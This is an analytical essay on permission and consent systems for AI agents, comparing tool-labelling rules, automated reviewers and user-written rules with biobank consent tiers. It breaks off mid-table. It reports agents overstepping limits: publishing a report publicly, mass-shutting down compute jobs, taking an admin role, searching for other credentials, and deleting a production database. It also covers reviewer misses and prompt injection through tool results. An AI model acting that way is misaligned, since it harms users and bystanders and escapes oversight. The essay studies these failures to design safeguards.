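If a calendar tool can create, change and delete events, a correct label for it has to include deletion, so a rule that never allows deletion would also stop the agent from adding train times to the calendar. The problem is worse for a tool that runs typed commands, because it can list a folder or erase it. Even a perfect classifier would have this problem, because both actions go through one tool and share one label.

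Labelling each call, as ConLeash does, separates these cases, but a model must judge each one separately. This takes seconds and allows the small inconsistencies that caused unnecessary prompts. AC4A also checks each call, but uses a function that a programmer wrote. The function can be fast and consistent, but it will repeat any mistake the programmer made, and AC4A has no independent way to detect it.

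An advantage of labeling tools rather than individual calls is that a person can check the labels. Three people could label 120 tools, but nobody will review the labels on every call an agent makes in a week. A sensible design might use checked tool labels for the broad categories and inspect a call's arguments only when the tool can do both harmless and harmful things. Yan lists inspecting the arguments of individual calls as future work.

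### How biobanks code consent for machines

Biobanks and genetic databases have faced a similar problem. A data access committee has to compare a researcher's plans with what donors agreed to, but the consent forms are often ambiguous. *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* (Lawson, Cabili and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a ban on "commercial use". Some committees have refused companies any access, while others have given them access but forbidden commercial purposes.

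Dyke and colleagues proposed an early remedy in 2016, a set of 19 Consent Codes. According to *Getting your DUCs in a row*, this was an unstructured set of labels, with no way to vary or reverse a code's meaning. The codes became the basis for the Data Use Ontology, a standard vocabulary that software can read. In 2021 it had 25 terms of two kinds. Permissions state what research is allowed, such as general research or research on a specific disease. Modifiers narrow a permission, for example to genetic studies only.

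The permissions form a hierarchy in which research on a specific disease is a type of health research, which is a type of general research. Software matches requests against these permissions much as ConLeash matches tool calls. A scientist studying melanoma can therefore find datasets whose donors agreed to melanoma research, health research or general research. A patient who circled yes only for cancer on the National Cancer Institute's tissue form would fit the disease-specific permission, with cancer as the disease.

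Lawson and colleagues report that more than 200,000 datasets carry these terms, but nearly all of them (203,900) belong to one Japanese network that counts each sample as a dataset. The other organizations that gave figures had labelled about 2,500 in total, which is still respectable for a standard approved in 2019.

The Data Use Oversight System (DUOS) uses the vocabulary to label both datasets and researchers' requests, and an algorithm compares the terms. *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* explains that the algorithm is meant to mirror the decisions of human committees. Cabili, Lawson and colleagues (2021) tested this approach in *Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight*. According to Lawson and colleagues' summary, the vocabulary matched about 96% of the consent terms in the datasets examined,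 and automated review maintained "efficacy and consistency". The two papers share lead authors, who had helped develop the system they were testing.

The 96% measures whether the vocabulary has a suitable term, while Yan's 69.0% measures whether a model picks the same terms as people do, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Even so, classifying requests is easier for biobanks, because researchers describe their own requests in the standard terms and a committee can ask them what they mean. An agent's tool calls arrive without a label, and the tool's description may come from someone the user has no reason to trust.

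Biobanks can also put the standard labels in the consent form itself, so that nobody has to interpret the wording years later. Agent tools could work similarly if their makers supplied the labels. AC4A already lets web developers mark the parts of a page that need permission, though this moves the labeling work to developers and depends on their honesty.

Despite these advantages, committees have not handed the decision over to software. *Facilitating Efficient and Compliant Data Access Management Through DUOS*, from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, describes the system as semi-automated, with oversight remaining with the committees. The committee members interviewed for *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators* all rejected full automation. Some welcomed the gain in speed, but they doubted that software could judge sensitive requests that depend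 on the ethical, legal and cultural setting of the data. A researcher can usually wait while a committee considers such a request, but an agent with a half-finished hotel booking often can't. Actions that fit no category are therefore more troublesome for an agent's user than for a biobank.

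## Which agent actions resist sorting into categories?

A donor who agrees to cancer research and nothing else is relying on more than the consent form. Tiers work in a biobank largely because of how researchers and committees handle requests, and six conditions seem to matter most:

1. The list of categories is short and changes slowly. The Data Use Ontology is only slightly longer than the list of codes it grew out of.
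2. Researchers describe each use before it happens.
3. Someone else, usually a committee, can check the description.
4. The committee can judge each use by itself.
5. The possible harms are similar. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* argues that once a sample is in storage, the physical risk is minimal, and the main dangers are leaks of personal information and research that conflicts with the donor's values.
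6. There is time to decide, because a stored sample can wait.

*Simplifying research access to genomics and health data with Library Cards* outlines an automated service that depends on several of these conditions. The service would confirm that a researcher is legitimate and then match the request to patients' consents, which is possible only because the request is made before anyone accesses the data.

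AI agents meet none of the six conditions fully, though some of the failures are much worse than others.

### Tools that can do almost anything

A short list of categories works only if each tool does a few recognizable things. A command shell, which runs typed instructions, can install software, send a file to a web server or erase a disk. Restricting its arguments helps less than it does with a payment tool, because one program can start another. If a user allows only commands that run Python scripts, because her task needs them, a script can still delete her files, contact any website or start a shell of its own.

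Anthropic considers such a rule essentially equivalent to allowing every command. It reports that 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written an allow rule for the shell by June 2026, including 5% who allowed any command and another 43% who allowed language interpreters such as Python. Auto mode ignores these rules because they would let commands skip the automated reviewer. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic acknowledges that any list of rules to ignore will be incomplete.

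Li and colleagues faced the same problem with ConLeash. Nobody can predict everything that arbitrary code will do, so ConLeash treats the output of any such program as sensitive. This caution probably causes prompts about harmless programs. For people who don't write code, the nearest equivalent is the web browser, where a click can send a message, buy a ticket or close an account.

Plain-language categories have gaps as well. In the simulated day that Yan used to test permission rules, 5 of the agent's 18 actions fell outside all four categories and ran without any rule. The task happened to require all five, so the gap did no damage. Yan had not meant the categories to be complete.

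A longer list would cover more but would be harder to answer. *Developing a Simplified Consent Form for Biobanking* raises this objection to tiers in biobanks that serve a broad range of research, where listing the types of research would be "burdensome and uninformative". It considers tiers easiest to offer when researchers collect samples for one condition, because the donor can then choose between research on that condition and all other research. Similarly, tiers are easier to offer for an agent that only manages a calendar than for a general-purpose agent, for which a list of action types would also be burdensome and uninformative.

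### Means the agent chooses while working

People usually give an agent a goal and let it choose the means, which is much of the reason to use one. The permissions a user grants when installing an app depend on knowing the app's needs in advance. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang et al., 2025) points out that an agent's needs often emerge only as it works, so no one has a description of the use to check beforehand.

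In its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic gave three examples of actions that auto mode's reviewer stopped inside the company:

- An upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude's fallback was to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, Claude attempted to shut down processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors.
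- Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

These accounts come from the company, which chose them for a post promoting the feature, so they show what can happen but not how often.

Uploading a file, managing jobs and granting access are all ordinary categories, and a user could reasonably have allowed any of them. The danger came from the destination, the number of processes and the breadth of the role, all of which Claude supplied. Someone could have written a rule against each of these, and the rules for the public site and the administrative role would have been simple, but that person would have had to foresee that the upload would fail.

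The company's internal log contains similar, smaller examples. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else. Another agent ran into a login error and started searching configuration files for other credentials. Anthropic instructs the reviewer to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. That rule depends on who made the choice, and a category of actions can't include that information.

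Checking the agent's account of an action is difficult too. Unlike a data access committee, Claude Code's reviewer doesn't see the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could mislead it, or tool results, because they may contain hidden instructions. If the user never mentioned a job number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found it in a query or made it up. Withholding this information makes the reviewer harder to deceive but less able to check the agent's claims, a tradeoff that a committee doesn't usually face.

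### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Allow rules apply to one call at a time, but harm can come from a sequence of calls. In Li and colleagues' office example, the agent also has permission to send email. Once its search reaches the home directory, it compresses the sensitive files there into an archive and emails the archive. The agent has permission to use every tool in this sequence. Even a rule against emailing the original files might not catch this, since the archive is a new file with a new name.

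ConLeash's sensitivity label stays with the data in the archive, so a rule against sending sensitive data to outside recipients blocks the email.

This works if the original label was right, but it can block too much when applied strictly. On the work trip, once the agent has read the passport scan, the passport number is part of the model's input, and any later message could contain it. A strict system would have to treat even the user's note to her host as sensitive. A looser one would need to detect whether the note contained the number, perhaps in a disguised form.

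Claude Code's reviewer treats commands joined in a chain as one action, and if the agent writes a program and then runs it, the reviewer examines the program. Its input also includes earlier tool calls in the session, so it may detect a harmful combination, but it isn't guaranteed to.

A combination of actions can do harm even when no sensitive file or hidden program is involved. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that gives a restaurant the user's address while trying to make a reservation. The attempt fails, so the agent tries another restaurant, but the first one still has the address. A user who allowed the agent to share her address for a booking probably expected only one restaurant to receive it. The example is hypothetical and comes from a three-day workshop of thirty experts in Valencia, but any agent that retries failed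 steps could cause the same problem.

### Different harms, and people who never agreed

A biobank can protect donors with the same safeguards across many studies, because the risk of a leak depends more on how it stores and shares data than on the study. An agent's mistakes are more varied. Anthropic's three cases involved exposing information, destroying work in progress and creating excessive access, which might do no harm until someone misused it. In Yan's simulated day, the agent tried to buy a $25 airport lounge pass and to read private messages, neither of which the task required. A refund would undo most of the harm from buying the pass, but the loss of privacy from reading the messages couldn't be reversed.

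Some of the harm also falls on people other than the user. The messages in a user's inbox contain information about those who wrote them, and the job an agent cancels may be a colleague's. Jenkins and colleagues ask whose consent should govern effects on bystanders who have never dealt with the agent. Yan's classifier has a separate label for actions that affect others, and that label could trigger a permission prompt. But the user would still answer the prompt, and although she can consider her colleague's interests, she can't consent on his behalf.

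Biobanks have this difficulty too, since a donor's genetic data reveals something about relatives who never consented. An ethics board can consider those relatives. For agents, fixed rules that the user did not write can partly fill that role. Claude Code's default rules, for example, block changes to shared resources and to jobs the agent didn't create.

Lack of time is not the most fundamental problem, because a permission system can hold a tool call for as long as necessary. The fare may rise or the user may be asleep, but the system can still wait. The danger comes when nothing holds the call, since even a quick committee can't stop a call that has already run. Li and colleagues cite a report that a coding agent in Cursor, a programming application, deleted a company's production database and all its backups in a single call, without a confirmation prompt.

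### The same action in a different task

Even a complete list of actions would not show which ones the user's task requires. In Yan's simulated day, the user had asked for a ride to the airport, so paying for one was necessary, but buying travel insurance and the lounge pass, which she had not asked for, was overreach. All three are purchases, and the insurance cost only $12, so a price limit would not have separated the ride from the other two.

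Users' preferences also make actions harder to categorize. Michael and Roesner imagine a product that allows passport details to go only to the websites of recognized airlines. The rule would frustrate a traveller who uses a specialist booking service, but would be too loose for someone who never wants an agent to share her passport details.

One answer is to work out new permissions for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains why this is more practical for agents than for employees. Companies give staff permissions by role because nobody could revise every person's access before every assignment. An agent's task arrives as text that software can read, so the system can calculate what access the agent needs from its role, the company's policy and the task. The agent never receives credentials it doesn't need for the task,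 so it can't misuse them, however capable it is.

This is a strong reply to the complaint that categories ignore the task. The agent booking the airport ride could receive access to a taxi service but not to an insurance site. It works less well when the task changes partway through. Permissions calculated from the original trip request would cover two hotel nights, but the host's email would then make a third necessary. The system could stop and ask the user, which is safe but interrupts her. It could instead recalculate the permissions to account for the email, but then an outsider's message would help determine what the agent may do, which is what prompt injection exploits.

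### Is the difference only one of degree?

A defender of categories could reply that biobanks have the same problems and use tiers anyway. Mikkelsen and colleagues describe a donor who agrees to cancer research on the unspoken assumption that it will not involve cloning human tissue. Cloning later becomes important in one kind of cancer research, so the category keeps its name but now includes something she would have refused. They also doubt that "public" and "private" research can be separate tiers, because so many public institutions work with companies. Linking data from several sources raises the risk of a leak, even when each source seems acceptable by itself. Wiertz and Boldt add that changes in the research context may invalidate an old consent if its terms were too broad.

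Much of this reply is right. The cloning example closely resembles Anthropic's failed upload. The donor pictured ordinary cancer research, and the person who wanted the report uploaded presumably pictured the internal drive. In both cases, a new method brought an unacceptable act into an acceptable category. Both happened because a tier or an allow rule records what someone chose but not why. Without the reason, neither a biobank administrator nor a permission system can tell how far the category may extend. Linked datasets are likewise an older version of the problem of permitted steps that combine.

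The reply is weaker on how anyone would notice a new method. Researchers normally have to submit a proposal before they can use cloning on stored samples, so someone has a chance to notice the change. This check may still fail. Mikkelsen and colleagues expect that the administrators in their example would release the samples because they have no record of the donor's objection. But one proposal can cover thousands of samples, which makes it worth reading carefully. An agent's new method, by contrast, may first appear as a single tool call among dozens, affecting one user who is doing something else.

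That difference comes from the institutions around the categories, so agent makers could narrow it. Asking the agent for a plan, as Claude Code's plan mode does, creates something like a research proposal. But the agent writes the plan before the upload fails. Requiring a new plan after every surprise would meet the biobank's conditions fairly well, but it would also bring back many of the interruptions that standing permissions are meant to remove.

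The difference is one of degree, but it is large enough to affect which remedies make sense. Because the boundaries between categories are blurred, Mikkelsen and colleagues concluded that biobanks should use broad consent, with strong ethical review and continuing information for participants, rather than finer tiers. If that argument is right for categories that shift over years, it is stronger for categories that can shift within an afternoon. More detailed permission lists would help an agent's user less than a good review of the actions those lists don't clearly cover.

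### Judging whether an action fits its context

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, offers one standard for such a review. It holds that a flow of information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting where people originally shared that information. Applying the theory requires identifying the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the "transmission principle", the condition under which the information is passed on.

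On the work trip, sending the passport scan to the hotel to register a guest may fit the norms of hotel stays, but sending it to a stranger who claims to work for the hotel does not. A rule about the mail tool or the passport file would treat the two messages alike, while contextual integrity separates them by recipient and purpose. *Context-Relative Norms Determine the Appropriate Type of Consent in Clinical Biobanks* applies the same theory to biobanks, treating voluntary consent as a transmission principle and using the norms of the context to determine which type of consent is suitable.

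People seem to decide about data partly in this way. Wu and colleagues gave 205 participants a range of scenarios in which an AI assistant might share their data. The participants' answers varied with the context but were fairly consistent within each one, and often resembled other people's answers. A model trained on these answers predicted decisions with 85.1% accuracy. Accuracy was 94.4% when the researchers counted only the model's most confident predictions, and 66.9% for a user whose earlier decisions it had not seen.

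These results are encouraging for a hard problem, but 85.1% accuracy means that about one decision in seven is wrong. The scenarios were also hypothetical and dealt only with access to data. Contextual integrity is likewise a theory about information, so it gives little guidance on a mass shutdown of computing jobs. Extending it to such actions would require norms for spending and deletion as well.

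The experts in Valencia disagreed about whether the theory suits agents. Some wanted to discard it because agents work in settings that don't yet have clear norms. Others thought the basic idea was sound but needed to be applied in a new way. Jenkins and colleagues note that an agent may turn one instruction into actions across several services, which makes the relevant context hard to identify in advance.

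The greatest drawback of judging actions by context is that users can't predict the decisions, which may change with details they never see. A user can predict what a rule like "never send files outside the company" will do, provided the software can recognize files and recipients.

An experiment in *“Allow” to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) shows how such judgements can go wrong. Agents operating mobile phones saw a pop-up in which a calendar app asked for access to contacts in order to share playlists, a request that makes little sense for a calendar. They were substantially more willing to approve the same pop-up during a calendar task than during a music task. The right answer sometimes depends on the task, but here the agents seem to have accepted a bad request because the app's name matched the task.

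Claude Code's reviewer makes a related mistake. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not mention overwriting the project's history. Anthropic has not found a change to the reviewer's instructions that fixes this without unacceptable drawbacks.

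Contextual judgement seems better used for cases that fixed rules leave open than as a replacement for those rules, because a "never" rule still protects the user when the reviewer misunderstands her.

### Actions that do suit categories

Capped payments are probably the clearest case where categories work. The amount is usually in the tool call, so ordinary software can compare it with the limit. If the user caps the work trip at $560, the agent may book a bad hotel, but she knows the most she can lose. The cap has to cover the total as well as each payment, or the agent could exceed the budget with a series of small purchases. The cap limits the cost of overreach but doesn't prevent it, since the $25 lounge pass would fit within it.

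Permission to read a named folder works for similar reasons. Software can check the location, reading leaves the files unchanged, and the user can look through the folder before she grants access. But the permission also covers anything she saves there later, so she should keep the passport scan elsewhere. The permission is much safer if sending still requires a prompt, because reading a file doesn't send it to a stranger.

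Some programming tasks are equally suited to sorting into categories. Auto mode drops broad allow rules but keeps narrow ones, such as a rule for running a code formatter. It also allows file edits inside the project without a check, which is reasonable because the user can inspect the changes through version control, which records successive versions of the files.

In all these cases, the limit applies whatever the agent's reason for acting, so nobody has to judge that reason. "Never" rules can have the same advantage. Rules against publishing to public sites and granting administrative roles would have stopped two of the three actions in Anthropic's examples, as long as the software recognized those actions. The mass shutdown is harder to prevent with such a rule, because stopping processes is routine on a computing cluster and a user would have to decide how many is too many.

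## What do people do when they can set standing rules in advance?

Yan's August 2026 user study tested whether people without a software background set standing rules, such as a spending cap or a "never" rule, when offered the chance, and whether doing so helps them. Most put off the decision, and the group with its own rules let through more overreach than the group that approved every action by hand.

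### One simulated day, three designs

Yan recruited US adults through an online testing service, excluded anyone who worked in the software industry, and paid each person $10 for about eleven minutes. After exclusions fixed in advance, 113 people remained. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day, which ran from sorting an inbox in the morning, through an afternoon trip to the airport, to finishing the travel plans in the evening. The task required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach:

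- calling the airport to confirm the flight;
- adding $12 travel insurance;
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet;
- reading recent bank transactions;
- posting publicly that the user was travelling;
- buying a $25 lounge pass;
- reading private messages.

Participants saw a plain description of each action, with nothing to mark it as required or overreach.

One group of 34 approved or refused every action. A second group of 44 had an automated reviewer, a language model that had checked each action against the task before the study. It let eight actions run and sent ten to the user, including all seven overreach actions. The third group, of 35, first chose allow, ask or never for each of Yan's four categories (spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and private information). Yan assigned each action to a category beforehand, so errors by the tool classifier could not affect the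 results.

| | Approved every action | Automated reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Permission prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time on decisions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan found that the group with its own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from the reviewer group was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the required actions ran in every group.

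The reviewer group's figure is a poor measure of the reviewer's performance, because the model flagged every overreach action and the participants then approved 46% of them. A reviewer that blocked those actions instead of asking about them would have stopped all seven.

Writing rules also did not reliably save time. The adjusted saving compared with approving everything was 13 seconds, with an interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Yan expects the savings to grow over longer use, since people write the rules once and prompts keep coming. That may be right, but participants' own choices removed only about two of the roughly seven prompts saved per person. The other five were for actions outside Yan's categories, which ran without a prompt for everyone in that group.

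### "Ask" puts the decision off

The 35 participants wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 "never" and 10 "allow". Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories.

An allow or never rule settles the decision in advance, while an ask rule only determines when the user will have to decide. Someone with four ask rules was therefore in almost the same position as someone who approved every action, except that five uncategorized actions ran without the user seeing them.

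The two groups answered their prompts differently, although on that reasoning they should have blocked about the same amount of overreach. Ask rules sent 199 overreach actions to the participants, who approved 133 (67%). People who reviewed every action by hand approved 40% of the overreach actions they saw. The rules group had the higher approval rate for all seven actions, including reading private messages, where it was 74% against 35%. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under allow rules, so participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 that went through.

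Part of this could be due to who saw the prompts. Someone firmly opposed to an agent reading her messages could write a never rule and so avoid the prompt, leaving more willing people to answer it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the rules settled only 46 overreach actions without a prompt. Even if participants had refused all of them, they would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54%. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt they had already taken precautions, or perhaps the groups differed by chance. Yan's data cannot identify the cause.

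Participants reported a high sense of control in all three designs, with no reliable differences between them. A user's sense of control is therefore a poor guide to whether her rules are stopping anything.

It is less clear how much harm the approvals did. Yan labeled actions by whether the assigned task required them, and a person who reads a prompt about $12 insurance and accepts it may simply want the insurance. All 31 participants in the rules group who were asked about calling the airport approved the call, as did most people in the other groups, and it is hard to see why they shouldn't have. Excluding that call, the rules group still approved more of its overreach prompts than the approve-everything group did (61% versus 32%).

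### Is there a gap between preference and commitment?

Yan interprets the results as showing a gap between having a preference and committing to a rule. People may know they want to decide case by case but be unwilling or unable to turn that preference into a rule that settles anything.

The study allows a partial test of this account by comparing the rules people wrote with answers they had given a few minutes earlier. Before the simulated day, everyone answered two example questions per category, using the same three options. For spending, one example was a small fee needed to finish an errand the user had requested, and the other was an optional extra she had not requested.

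| Answers to the two examples | Number of cases | Became an ask rule |
|---|---|---|
| Different from each other | 66 | 53 |
| "Ask" both times | 52 | 51 |
| "Allow" both times or "never" both times | 22 | 10 |

Only the last row can include cases where someone had a firm preference but declined to turn it into a rule, and there are ten of them. In the middle row, participants preferred "ask" and almost always chose it as their rule. In the first row, no single allow or never rule could have matched both answers. Most of the ask rules can therefore be explained without any special reluctance to commit, because they came from people who had wanted to decide each time or whose wishes differed within a category.

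The results of the sixteen "never" rules suggest that people were right to be cautious about committing. Ten of the rules covered private information, where the day contained only overreach, and they stopped 20 overreach actions without blocking anything the task required. The other six stopped 11 overreach actions and 11 required ones.

Wu and colleagues' study of data permissions also supports the view that the categories were too coarse, because people's answers depended on context. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which tests whether language models can simulate people's privacy choices, summarizes the study as finding that the same person would share her location with one app and refuse it to another. The study's answer options were "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" and "never". These improved on allow, ask and never in one respect, since the middle two let a person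 decide for now without committing herself for later.

Two findings do favor Yan's account. Twenty-three of 35 participants chose "ask" for private information, although both of their examples described an agent opening something it had no instruction to open. They could have chosen a general "never", though they could not know that the day would contain no legitimate reason to read private data. Participants also sometimes approved overreach actions of a kind they had earlier answered with "never". They did so on 24 of the 56 occasions when an ask rule brought up such an action. A never rule would have held them to their first answer, but it is uncertain whether that would have served them better, because they gave the first answer about an example and the second after seeing the details of an actual request.

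Yan expects people to keep choosing "ask" and proposes remedies that work with that habit. Before the user picks a rule, an interface could show which actions would trigger prompts and how often. It could also detect that a user always approves messages to one person and offer an allow rule for that recipient alone. Yan notes that this second idea calls for care, because a rule that suits one case may not fit a later one. This sometimes happened in tests with simulated users of Janus, a research system by Brigham and colleagues that turns one decision into a broader rule.

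### How much weight the experiment can bear

Yan is the only author, and the study has not been repeated. Its participants had no money, messages or reputation at stake, and no other work for the prompts to interrupt. They had read in the instructions that "your job is to make decisions as it acts", so some may well have chosen "ask" because deciding seemed to be the point of the exercise.

The study also did not assign everyone at random. Random assignment left only 16 usable participants in the rules group, and Yan then recruited 19 more for that group alone. In the original sample, the gap between the rules group and the approve-everything group was 25.0 points (9.8 to 40.2), so the later recruits did not create the effect. But with only 16 people in the rules group, the size of that gap is very uncertain.

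The designs also differed in several ways, including when people decided and which actions they saw, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. It is fairly good evidence that four coarse rules with an "ask" option don't protect ordinary users better than prompts do, but weak evidence about more specific rules, which participants couldn't write.

### Developers who allow too much

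Anthropic's usage data for Claude Code show the opposite tendency. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for the shell, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Nearly all of these users had written a rule that permits almost anything, though the proportion is about half if Anthropic's breakdown counts only users who wrote rules. 62% of users had at some point either switched to bypassPermissions or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

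Anthropic published these figures to argue for making auto mode the default, so it had a reason to pick ones that make hand-written rules look bad. They also measure something different from Yan's figures, because everyone in Yan's third group had to choose four rules, while rules are optional in Claude Code. About half of its users had written no allow rule for the shell. The figures don't show how many users had also written never rules.

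Even with these differences, one group committed to very little and the other to far too much, and their circumstances explain much of the contrast. Yan's participants faced at most 18 prompts in a few minutes. A developer may face dozens or hundreds a day, each holding up work that matters to her, and people tend to pay less attention to prompts they see that often. She can also repair some mistakes more easily. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners and a follow-up survey, found that their permission decisions depended on the scope of the action, its risk, the task and the environment. Practitioners also cared about whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened. Version control makes both reasonably easy for code, whereas a public post about someone's travel plans may not be reversible in any useful sense. A broad allow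 rule is therefore less risky in a test project than in a personal inbox, but the same rule still applies when the developer connects her agent to a live database.

The available settings also led the two groups to choose differently. Most of Yan's categories mixed useful actions with overreach, so only "ask" let people allow one and block the other. A developer whose agent writes and runs a new Python script every few minutes can't write a rule for each script in advance, so she needs the broad rule if she wants the prompts to stop. Neither group had rules that fit, and interruptions were a much bigger burden for the developers.

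The breadth of a rule also depends on how the software turns a click into a rule. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes how one of them, OpenCode, handles "always allow". If the user clicks it for a command that commits changes with the version control program Git, that one click creates a rule for Git commits only, and other Git commands still need their own permission. OpenCode decides how much the rule covers using a list of about 130 entries that record how many words of a command identify what it does. ConLeash's bounded permissions follow a similar idea, and participants in that study made permanent choices more often when the choices had limits. This is some evidence that people would be more willing to set standing rules if the rules more closely matched what they wanted to allow.

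### What donors choose

Biobank donors commit themselves much more readily than Yan's participants did. In the CHRIS study, where everyone had to answer every question, Mascalzoni and colleagues report that 99.7% agreed to share their data with research partners, 98.6% agreed to share it through databases, and 86.5% allowed their samples and data to be used after death or incapacity. Participants could not choose "ask me each time" for any of these questions, but 99.7% agreed to further contact, including requests for consent to new studies.

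When choices are optional, most donors skip them. Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*, analysed the real choices of 18,212 people in an Australian genetic screening project. Participants could answer ten questions about future research on an optional page, but 76.5% made no selections and gave broad consent elsewhere in the process. This is weak evidence that they were content with broad consent, because 91.3% of the main website's users who made no selections had never opened the page. Where an alternative form put the questions in the normal sequence, 75 of 86 people answered them, as did all 132 people in a pilot where staff sat beside them. These two groups were small and not randomly chosen, but the difference is large enough to take seriously. If an AI agent's users have to go and find a settings page,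 most will probably leave it unused too.

Donors who do choose tend to distinguish between recipients. Of the 4,288 people who answered the Australian questions, 78.2% would share with universities, 59.2% with governments and 33.7% with commercial organizations. Only 31.1% said yes to every listed organization and use. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Perspectives About Decisions to Share Medical Data and Biospecimens for Research*, found a similar pattern among 1,246 patients at two Californian medical centres. The centres honoured the patients' choices during the study. Almost everyone would share something with their own institution, but 47.4% would share nothing with for-profit ones. 72.9% shared selectively, 23.4% shared everything with anyone, and 3.7% shared nothing. Yan's "send or publish" category put a dinner reply and a public post under one rule, so it didn't let people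 distinguish between recipients, which they may find easy to do.

The form's design also influences what people choose. Kim and colleagues randomly gave patients different versions of the form. Patients shared more when they had to deselect items they wanted to withhold than when they had to select items they wanted to share. This held for all 59 items before adjustment for patients' characteristics and for all but one afterwards. Listing 59 items instead of 18 categories made a difference for only 14 items, or nine after adjustment. In agent settings, too, the defaults may matter more than how finely the categories are divided.

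People's choices also depend on the range of options they are offered. D'Abramo, Schildmann and Vollmann (2015), in *Research participants' perceptions and views on consent for biobank research*, describe an American experiment by McGuire and colleagues in which donors received one of three consent forms, some with fewer options than others. At first, 83.9% agreed to public release of their genetic data. After hearing about all the options, 53.1% did, while 33.1% chose release through a restricted database and 13.7% refused any sharing. Many people evidently prefer a middle option when they know there is one. Removing "ask" from an agent's settings would produce firmer rules, but people would accept some of them only because the option they preferred was missing.

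The donors' middle option, a restricted database, limits who may use the data and then lets research proceed, whereas Yan's, an ask rule, sets no limit. Relatively few donors want a new request each time. In a survey of 279 research participants by Valle-Mansilla and colleagues, which D'Abramo and colleagues also review, 29.7% preferred to be contacted again before any new research. Eikemo, Roten and Vaaler (2022), in *Research based on existing clinical data and biospecimens*, sent a questionnaire to 1,049 recently discharged hospital patients, and the vast majority of those who replied wanted either to be informed of research on their data or to hear nothing about it. In the Australian project, 57.5% of those who answered wanted a notice every time someone shared their information.

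A notice informs the user without holding up the work, but the settings "allow", "ask" and "never" don't provide for one. "Allow, and tell me" might suit some of the actions that Yan's participants put under "ask", such as moving a promotional email to the trash, because the user could still reverse them after reading the notice. But with bank records or private messages, she would learn of the intrusion only after the agent had read them.

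## When should an agent stop and ask again?

Most of the rules that Yan's participants wrote left the decision to a later permission prompt, so it matters what triggers one. Under just-in-time re-consent, the software prompts the user when an action would go beyond what they agreed to. If it prompts too rarely, the agent can overstep those limits, but if it prompts too often, the user is likely to click "allow" without reading.

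### Five triggers on the work trip

An agent could ask again when an action crosses an agreed boundary, when a step can't be undone, when the plan changes, when something would go to a new recipient, or when the cost exceeds a limit. To compare these triggers, suppose the agent arranging the two-night work trip attempts seven actions with real consequences. The user requested three of them: a $150 non-refundable rail ticket, two refundable hotel nights at $170 each, and the message to the host. The other four are the surprises described earlier: the third hotel night, the passport scan, the cancelled dinner (the calendar notifies her colleague immediately), and the forwarded invoices.

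| Ask again when | Prompts about requested actions | Prompts about surprises | Main thing it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action crosses an agreed boundary | None | 4 | The fare being non-refundable |
| The step can't be undone | 2 (fare, message to host) | 3 (passport, dinner, invoices) | The third night |
| The plan changes | None | Up to 3 (third night, passport, dinner) | The invoices, if the agent doesn't report the change |
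| The recipient is new | None | 3 (passport, dinner, invoices) | The third night |
| The total exceeds $560 | None | 1 (third night) | The passport, dinner and invoices |

The boundary trigger works best here, but only because her request was unusually exact. If she had written "sort out my trip to the meeting", the agent would have had few boundaries to check. The irreversibility trigger works even with a vague request. She may welcome its prompt about the fare, but she probably doesn't need one about the message to the host.

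Combining triggers quickly increases the number of prompts. An agent using all five would ask before six of the seven actions, all except the original hotel booking.

A changed plan is also harder to detect than a new recipient or a higher amount, because the software often has to rely on the agent to report the change. An agent following a stranger's hidden instructions may not report it.

### Do models ask when they should?

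Many products leave part of this detection to the model, which developers train or instruct to pause before certain actions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that in tests the agent asked for confirmation before 91.0% of the actions that required it, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate because of limitations in the test. Among critical actions, the agent asked before every financial transaction and every change to sharing permissions, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. In sensitive places such as email and bank accounts, a "watch mode" also paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation.

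OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which models were given office tasks with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files, designed to provoke mistakes. OpenAI counted the runs that ended in unintended outcomes, both with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when it must stop for the user's approval. Users get this policy by default.

| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
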